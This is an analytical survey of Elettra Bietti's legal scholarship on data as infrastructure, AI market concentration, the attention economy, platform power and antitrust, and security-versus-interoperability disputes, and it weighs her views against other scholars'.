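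In *Public Utility for What?*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen, whose work Bietti has drawn on since the consent article, takes a position close to Bietti's. Cohen observes that AI governance has focused on models and their uses and neglected the datasets behind them. She thinks the very large datasets of dominant AI providers are quickly becoming infrastructure, and that this explains some of the most persistent problems with generative AI.

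Purtova and Newell (2025), in *Against Data Fixation*, would rather stop regulating "data" altogether, because they think the focus on data distracts from the real problems. They separate problems that depend on what information means, such as a leaked diagnosis that harms a patient because somebody understands it, from problems that don't, such as a computer virus that can shut down a hospital without anyone reading anything.

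Bietti agrees with them that data is not self-contained. But if data is inseparable from chips and interfaces, one could ask why the whole system should be named after it. Her best answer is probably the practical one that data protection and antitrust authorities already have powers over data, and a broader concept of data lets them use those powers on more of the system.

### Concentration in AI markets

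Bietti's idea of data as infrastructure underlies her prediction, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, that concentration in AI is "almost a certainty". Besides data and computing power, she pointed to the need for storage and sophisticated chips. She welcomes regulators' growing interest in data as an input to AI but thinks their view is still too narrow, because they tend to ask who has an advantage in data without considering everything that makes the data useful.

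Her reasoning is partly economic. If training a competitive model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs much less, only a few companies will be able to stay in the market. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, adds that companies compete as ecosystems of devices and services. They use data from one product to improve another and to keep customers from leaving, which helps them expand into neighboring markets. Radsch finds that courts and competition authorities still struggle to account for this.

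Bietti's prediction of concentration looks stronger for computing power than for the models themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies all offer capable models, and customers can switch between many of them. This is evidence against monopoly, but Bietti predicted only concentration. Far fewer companies supply advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing, and Google makes its own chips, rents out computing power, trains models and owns products that can use them. Bietti gives no threshold for "concentration", which makes her claim hard to refute.

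Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, treat these layers separately. They warn that a company could dominate one layer and extend its power into the next, but also discuss factors that might lessen or prevent this. Their view is more cautious than "almost a certainty" and seems to fit the evidence so far better.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, takes the opposing side. It argues that existing antitrust remedies for monopolization and exclusive dealing can deal with abuses after they happen, and that broader rules would discourage companies from improving their platforms and models. It also opposes making personal data the property of users, arguing that this would make data scarcer and competition more expensive. Bietti rejects data ownership too, but because she thinks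 it would leave the larger system unchanged.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether regulators should wait. Acting early may do more harm than good if a lead in AI is temporary, but if data, chips and customers reinforce each other, a court case that takes several years may end too late to restore competition.

### Attention

Companies that gather data also need people to keep looking at their products. Bietti's article "The Data-Attention Imperative", forthcoming in the *Florida Law Review*, connects data gathering with this need for attention. Bietti writes that attention "is a relationship between people and their environment". People direct their attention, but material, social and economic conditions shape how they do it. Someone who checks their phone forty times a day may have weak self-control, but they may also have an employer who expects quick replies, friends who organize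 everything in a group chat, and an app that sends alerts whenever they stop using it.

Platforms turn this relationship into something they can count and sell. An advertiser may pay each time an ad appears, or only when somebody clicks on it. Software often auctions the space while the page loads, and bids rise with how much the seller knows about the person. Because data makes attention more valuable and attention produces more data, a platform that depends on advertising has a reason to want more of both.

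In a February 2024 abstract, Bietti wrote that the average American spends more than eight hours a day using digital media on phones and computers. She argued that privacy, antitrust and free speech law all do little about overuse and addiction. An app could collect almost no personal data and still be hard to put down. Antitrust law promotes competition, but companies that compete for people's time may become better at taking it. In the United States, rules about what a feed shows people can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects many of a platform's editorial choices.

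If attention depends on people's surroundings, the obvious thing to regulate is those surroundings, which could mean limiting autoplay, endless feeds and alerts, or the advertising that makes them profitable. Telling users to be more disciplined would not address the problem, nor would the screen-time reminders that Bietti had earlier called ethics washing. Outside the article, she has also discussed the subject at her April 2025 workshop and in a conversation on GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, about how and how not to regulate these markets.

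In *Attention Capitalism*, John Newman (2026) surveys how property, contract, privacy, antitrust and tax law treat the exchange of attention for services. He argues that technology and market forces did not make these markets inevitable, and that the law has consistently favored businesses that extract attention and has concentrated power in corporations. For example, many governments tax a paid subscription, but a user who gets the same service by watching ads owes no tax.

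Bietti's complaint that existing law fails to help with overuse is compatible with Newman's view but milder. If Newman is right, a new attention law would not be enough, because the older rules would still push companies toward advertising. Bietti's own consent article supports him, since it describes the law as enabling and encouraging the data business by relying on a click for consent.

A skeptic could object that the eight hours include films, news and conversations with friends, so the total doesn't show how much of that time people regret. Researchers also disagree about how far social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health, which Bietti mentions among the harms people attribute to overuse. Many users would also rather watch ads than pay.

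Scanlon's test works well for Bietti's argument about privacy terms but is less useful for questions about attention. Few people feel they express themselves by accepting a cookie policy, so they lose little if the law decides it for them. Choosing what to read or watch is much closer to running one's own life. A legal cap on an adult's screen time would therefore be hard to defend, even if the harms were well established. A rule that made autoplay optional would be much easier to defend, because people could still watch as much as they liked.

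## Platform power and antitrust law

Much of Bietti's legal scholarship concerns platform power, a platform company's ability to use its control of data, attention and technical systems to shape what users and competitors can do. Changing one feature of an app, such as making autoplay optional, would leave the company about as powerful as before. She examines how a few companies gained so much power and what the law can do about it.

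### How the open internet became concentrated

In *A Genealogy of Digital Platform Regulation*, Bietti (2023) traces arguments about internet regulation from the 1990s onward. A genealogy here is a history of ideas that shows how people came to take certain beliefs for granted. She finds three early views and a present-day version of each.

Anarcho-libertarians wanted governments to stay out of cyberspace, and some people still oppose nearly all regulation of platforms. Liberals accept a role for law, but usually want it to work through individual rights, choice and fair competition. Bietti classes many current proposals as liberal, including self-regulation, data protection, competition law, public utility regulation and fiduciary duties, which would require a platform to be loyal to its users much as a lawyer must be to clients. Critical scholars, roughly speaking, think the liberal approach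 leaves too much private power in place.

In an essay for ProMarket (2022), she illustrates the history with free software. In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman and others objected to proprietary software such as Bell Labs' Unix. They wrote a license that lets anyone reuse a program as long as they pass on the same freedoms. Other activists then wanted to free music, films and writing from copyright. They were fighting some of the most powerful companies of the time, but their ideas also suited Google. It could profit from the data and attention that free sharing produced without owning what people shared. Bietti writes that the copyright fight between Hollywood and YouTube left users behind.

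Bietti thinks this history led regulators to overlook problems with free markets. They worried about restraints on individual freedom and expected private choice and competition to solve other problems. So privacy law relied on consent, and antitrust law tolerated monopolies whose services were cheap or free.

Bietti's argument is persuasive as a history of the American debate, but it doesn't show that ideas caused the concentration. Europeans had stricter privacy law and ended up on the same American platforms. Network effects explain a lot of that, because each person who joins Facebook makes it more useful to their friends. Bietti can reply that network effects exist everywhere and that governments still choose whether to restrain the companies that benefit.

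Bietti sees promise both in treating platforms as public utilities and in decentralizing the digital economy. Utility regulation can leave a single dominant search engine in place, while decentralization spreads control among more companies or communities. She thinks the two strategies overlap. For example, a rule that makes a dominant platform open its network can help small competitors grow. Decentralization also has to be maintained, since the early internet was decentralized but didn't stay that way.

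### Companies that make their own markets

A monopolist in an ordinary market can raise prices. In *Self-Regulating Platforms and Antitrust Justice*, Bietti (2022) argues that a company like Amazon has a further kind of power because it also makes the market. It decides which sellers customers see, what fees those sellers pay and what data they get. A competitor who dislikes these rules has to build another marketplace and persuade buyers and sellers to move there, because offering a better product on Amazon isn't enough.

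Bietti thinks American courts have struggled with platform power, and her main example is the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Ohio v. American Express*. American Express charged merchants a fee for each purchase and gave rewards to cardholders. Its contracts prohibited merchants from steering customers toward other cards. The majority treated merchants and cardholders as two sides of a single market and looked at the combined effect. Merchants paid more, but the number of transactions had grown, so the majority found no violation. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have looked at the merchants' side alone and asked whether the contracts stopped card companies from competing for merchants with lower fees.

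In Bietti's view, neither opinion explained what market power means for a platform. The majority looked for higher prices and lower output, but many platforms charge users nothing and want as much activity as possible. She cites an antitrust complaint about online advertising that quotes a Google employee as saying that opaque charges on both sides gave the company flexibility. If ad buyers pushed for lower prices, Google could take more from the sellers, and vice versa.

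This example suggests that prices still matter, provided one looks at the platform's total cut rather than what either side pays. But it supports her point that a court can miss a platform's power if it studies only one price.

### What antitrust law is for

The Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil split into 34 companies in 1911, and a 1982 settlement broke up AT&T. But by then, Robert Bork and other Chicago School scholars had begun to persuade courts that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare.

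Hovenkamp (2026) defends a version of this position in *Fairness and Redistribution in Antitrust Law*, arguing that many parts of the legal system promote a fair distribution of wealth but that antitrust law isn't one of them. He says it should target monopoly and practices that reduce output, and judge them by prices, output, quality and innovation. A defender can add that judges can at least try to measure these things but have no agreed measure of fairness, and that taxes also reach rich people who own no part of any monopoly.

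In her reply, Bietti argues against what antitrust scholars call the separability thesis, which says that antitrust should maximize total economic welfare and leave its distribution to other laws. Chicago School scholars often measure welfare by Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. By this measure, a merger that brings shareholders $100 million and costs customers $60 million is efficient because the shareholders could compensate the customers and still be $40 million better off, whether or not they do.

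Bietti objects that compensation rarely follows. She cites research linking the consumer-welfare approach to income inequality, and an estimate that consumers lose more than a trillion dollars a year to wealthy corporations, executives and shareholders. She adds that lenient merger policy has raised prices in some sectors, a failure even by the Chicago School's own standard. Money may also not repair some of the harms that concern her, such as pervasive surveillance or a distorted public debate.

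The point about compensation works better against Bork than against Hovenkamp. Bork's "consumer welfare" included gains to shareholders, so he could have approved the merger in the example. Hovenkamp looks at prices and output, and would probably object to a merger that cost customers $60 million. A legislature's failure to tax monopoly profits also doesn't mean that judges would distribute them well. The harms that money can't repair give Bietti a better argument, since no later tax could make up for them.

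Posner and Sunstein (2022) take a middle position in *Antitrust and Inequality*. They point out that monopoly profits go to shareholders at the expense of workers and consumers, so good enforcement should already reduce inequality. They suggest that agencies could reduce it further by focusing on the markets that matter most to people with low incomes. This would address part of Bietti's concern without changing the legal standard, but it would do little about surveillance.

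### Rawlsian antitrust

Bietti draws on John Rawls for a deeper justification for bringing justice into antitrust law. In her August 2023 working paper *Rawls and Antitrust's Justice Function*, Bietti (2023) writes that the Biden administration's turn toward fairness had met public backlash and resistance from judges. She hopes Rawls's ideas can give the opposing camps a common language. Her "Rawlsian Antitrust", probably a later version of this paper, won the best junior scholar paper prize at the 2025 conference of the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA).

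The argument begins with Rawls's claim that justice concerns a society's main institutions before individual deals. Rawls noticed that a long series of fair bargains can leave a few people with so much wealth that later bargains are no longer fair. Somebody therefore has to keep the background conditions fair over time.

The next premise is that antitrust law is part of this background. Bietti argues that law creates markets, and antitrust rules help decide which companies may combine and how a dominant company may treat others. If so, antitrust law already affects whether people deal with each other as equals, and its designers can't avoid questions of justice by talking only about efficiency.

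Bietti derives two functions for antitrust from Rawls, one structural and one corrective. Roughly, the structural function is to keep background conditions fair by preventing excessive concentrations of power, and the corrective function is to put right particular wrongs. Blocking a merger would be mainly structural, while making a company compensate a competitor it unlawfully excluded would be mainly corrective. The structural function helps explain why a merger can be objectionable even when neither company has done anything wrong.

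Her 2022 essay gives the clearest view of the reforms that go with this outlook. It starts partly from the program of the Neo-Brandeisians, who want to revive the antimonopoly tradition of Justice Louis Brandeis. They propose strong presumptions against some mergers, a new offense of abuse of dominance, tougher remedies, more powers for the FTC, and rules on interoperability and data portability. Bietti shares much of this agenda but finds their focus on "bigness" too crude.

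Bietti would also change how authorities describe harm. In its first complaint against Facebook, the FTC said that users lacked a choice of social networks. She would start from the purpose of social networking and ask whether people have reasonable access to it without manipulation, discrimination or addictive design. This is a richer account of harm, but a judge would need to decide what counts as manipulation and how much is too much.

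Her more ambitious proposals would give large platforms incentives to help smaller competitors survive, and give the public a say in matters such as how much data companies collect. For the longer term, she draws on Rawls's late work, in which he rejected welfare-state capitalism because it lets a few people control most productive property. He preferred either a "property-owning democracy", which spreads that property widely, or a liberal form of socialism.

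Cooperation is an awkward ideal for antitrust law, which prohibits many kinds of cooperation between competitors. Bietti supported the Massachusetts bills against landlords who coordinate rents through software. She would presumably distinguish sharing a network from fixing a price, but competitors who meet to discuss a shared network can end up discussing prices too.

Rawls's work supports Bietti's position less clearly than it seems to. In *A Theory of Justice*, he divided government into branches, with one keeping markets competitive and preventing unreasonable market power, and others handling transfers to the poor and the taxation of wealth. This resembles the division of labor that Bietti criticizes. His late work suits her position better because it favors spreading ownership from the start over redistributing income afterward. But people who reject Rawls's view of economic justice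 have little reason to adopt his vocabulary, so a consensus on Rawlsian terms seems unlikely.

The idea also has a precedent. Pike (2021), in *Rawlsian Antitrust*, had already used Rawls to try to reconcile competition with equality.

### Break up or regulate?

Even people who agree about the purpose of antitrust law disagree about whether to break up large platforms or regulate them. In *Experimentalism in Digital Platform Markets*, Bietti (2024) argues against framing the question as a choice between the two.

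Antitrust authorities usually act after a suspected violation, against a particular company, and try to restore competition. Utility regulators set rules in advance, often for a supplier they expect to remain dominant. Bietti argues that lawyers exaggerate this contrast by imagining antitrust as an occasional correction of self-regulating markets, and utility regulation as rigid interference that limits choice and innovation.

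Bietti thinks antitrust and regulation are converging. A platform's position as gatekeeper now matters more in antitrust cases, and new regulation is often meant to create competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, as a utility regulator would, but many of the rules help competitors reach customers. A later American case also fits her account. In September 2025 a federal judge declined to break up Google over its search monopoly and instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors, a remedy a utility regulator might have chosen.

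Bietti arranges the possibilities by when the law acts and whether it disperses power or supervises it. These examples show how the combinations differ:

| | Disperse power | Supervise power |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | The AMERICA Act, a bill to make the largest online advertising companies sell parts of their business | Utility rules that require open access or fair rates |
| After a lawsuit | The breakup of AT&T | The Microsoft settlement, which left the company whole but restricted its conduct |

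Experimentalism means trying and combining these tools, and adjusting them as technology and politics change. In *How Not to Regulate Digital Platforms* (2023), Bietti asks regulators to learn from past mistakes, treat infrastructure and markets as things the law can reshape, and use antitrust and utility law together in the public interest.

Bietti was replying to Paul Gowder, who wanted to keep platform companies intact and make them more democratic. She doubts that this can work while the companies control how users communicate. Each user has a separate relationship with the platform, which makes it hard for users to organize against it. Even if users voted on content rules, the company would still control the system through which people learn about the vote.

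Bietti gives regulators reasons to be flexible but no clear test for when an experiment has failed and a rule should be dropped, and companies need some idea of what the law will require next year. Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, prefers antitrust for most threats to platform competition because it deals with companies one at a time. ICLE's white paper *Steering in the Fog* criticizes the DMA for removing the need to prove harmful effects and leaving companies no efficiency defense. Bietti may be right that the goals of antitrust and regulation overlap, but their procedures still differ greatly.

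In *Trinko*, a telecommunications case, the Supreme Court said that antitrust enforcement adds little where a regulator already polices competition. Bietti rejects this reasoning for American platforms, but concedes that it would be more plausible if the United States had regulation as strong as the EU's.

The article circulated from 2022 as "Structuring Digital Platform Markets". It was nominated under that title for best academic article in the 2024 Antitrust Writing Awards, which the publisher Concurrences runs with George Washington University (Northeastern University School of Law, 2024). Her later CV does not list a win.

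Bietti has also written with Friso Bostoen and Jaquelene Mwangi about competition regulation outside the United States and Europe. Bietti lists their article, "Regulating Competition in African Digital Markets: From Form to Substance", as forthcoming in the *German Law Journal*. The subtitle suggests that the article considers how rules work in practice, not just which rules a country adopts.

### Security and interoperability

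Interoperability lets users leave a dominant product without losing contact with everyone who stays. Regulators like it because it can weaken network effects without breaking up the company, but companies often argue that opening their systems would make them less secure. Judges have difficulty checking this claim because the company usually knows its own system best.

*"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025), which Bietti wrote with Daji Landis and Sunoo Park of New York University, offers a way to examine such claims. The three searched the European Commission's competition database, found 14 relevant cases involving interoperability requirements for digital technology, and sorted the security concerns that companies had raised into three categories. The paper is probably an earlier version of Bietti's similarly titled paper for a 2026 IEEE security symposium.

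When the systems can't yet work together, building a secure connection between them is an engineering concern. Encrypted messaging is the main example. WhatsApp and a competing app may protect messages in different ways, and connecting them without weakening either one's security is a hard research problem.

Vetting becomes a concern when outside products can already run on a system and the owner decides which to allow. Apple checks iPhone apps much more strictly than Mac software, which suggests that the level of control is partly a business choice. Vetting can also be lucrative. Landis and colleagues calculate that Apple's 30% App Store commission on a €1 app with six million downloads in a year would come to €1.8 million. The developer would owe more, €2.5 million, under the fee Apple introduced for distribution outside the store, which charged €0.50 for each install after the first million.

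A hybrid concern combines the two. The company has kept a function for its own products, so it must both build access for outsiders and decide who gets it. Contactless payment on the iPhone is a good test case for the four questions Landis and colleagues ask.

They ask how interoperation conflicts with Apple's economic incentives. Apple reserved the iPhone's tap-to-pay function for Apple Pay, and opening it to other wallet apps would make Apple Pay compete for those payments.

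They also ask whether the security argument favors the same conduct as those incentives. Here, both favor keeping competitors out. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but a company can profit from a security measure that users need.

Apple had to give other apps a safe route to the phone's short-range radio and to the Secure Element, a protected chip that stores payment information. It also had to approve developers, who must meet privacy and security standards. Android phones offer a way for outside payment apps to work without the secure chip.

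Apple's security work was real, but it didn't require Apple to exclude all other wallet developers. The Secure Element has internal barriers, and payment data can pass from it to the payment processor without going through the app. Far fewer companies want to build a wallet than an ordinary app, so Apple can check each one carefully. After the European Commission intervened, Apple opened the payment function to approved developers.

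The framework can't determine how much extra risk is worth accepting for more competition, and Landis and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers. Most of their case studies involve Apple, although they point to similar disputes elsewhere. Britain required large banks to share customer data with outside services despite the banks' security concerns. Brazil's central bank built the instant-payment system Pix itself, so it had to deal with the security concerns instead of leaving them to a private gatekeeper.
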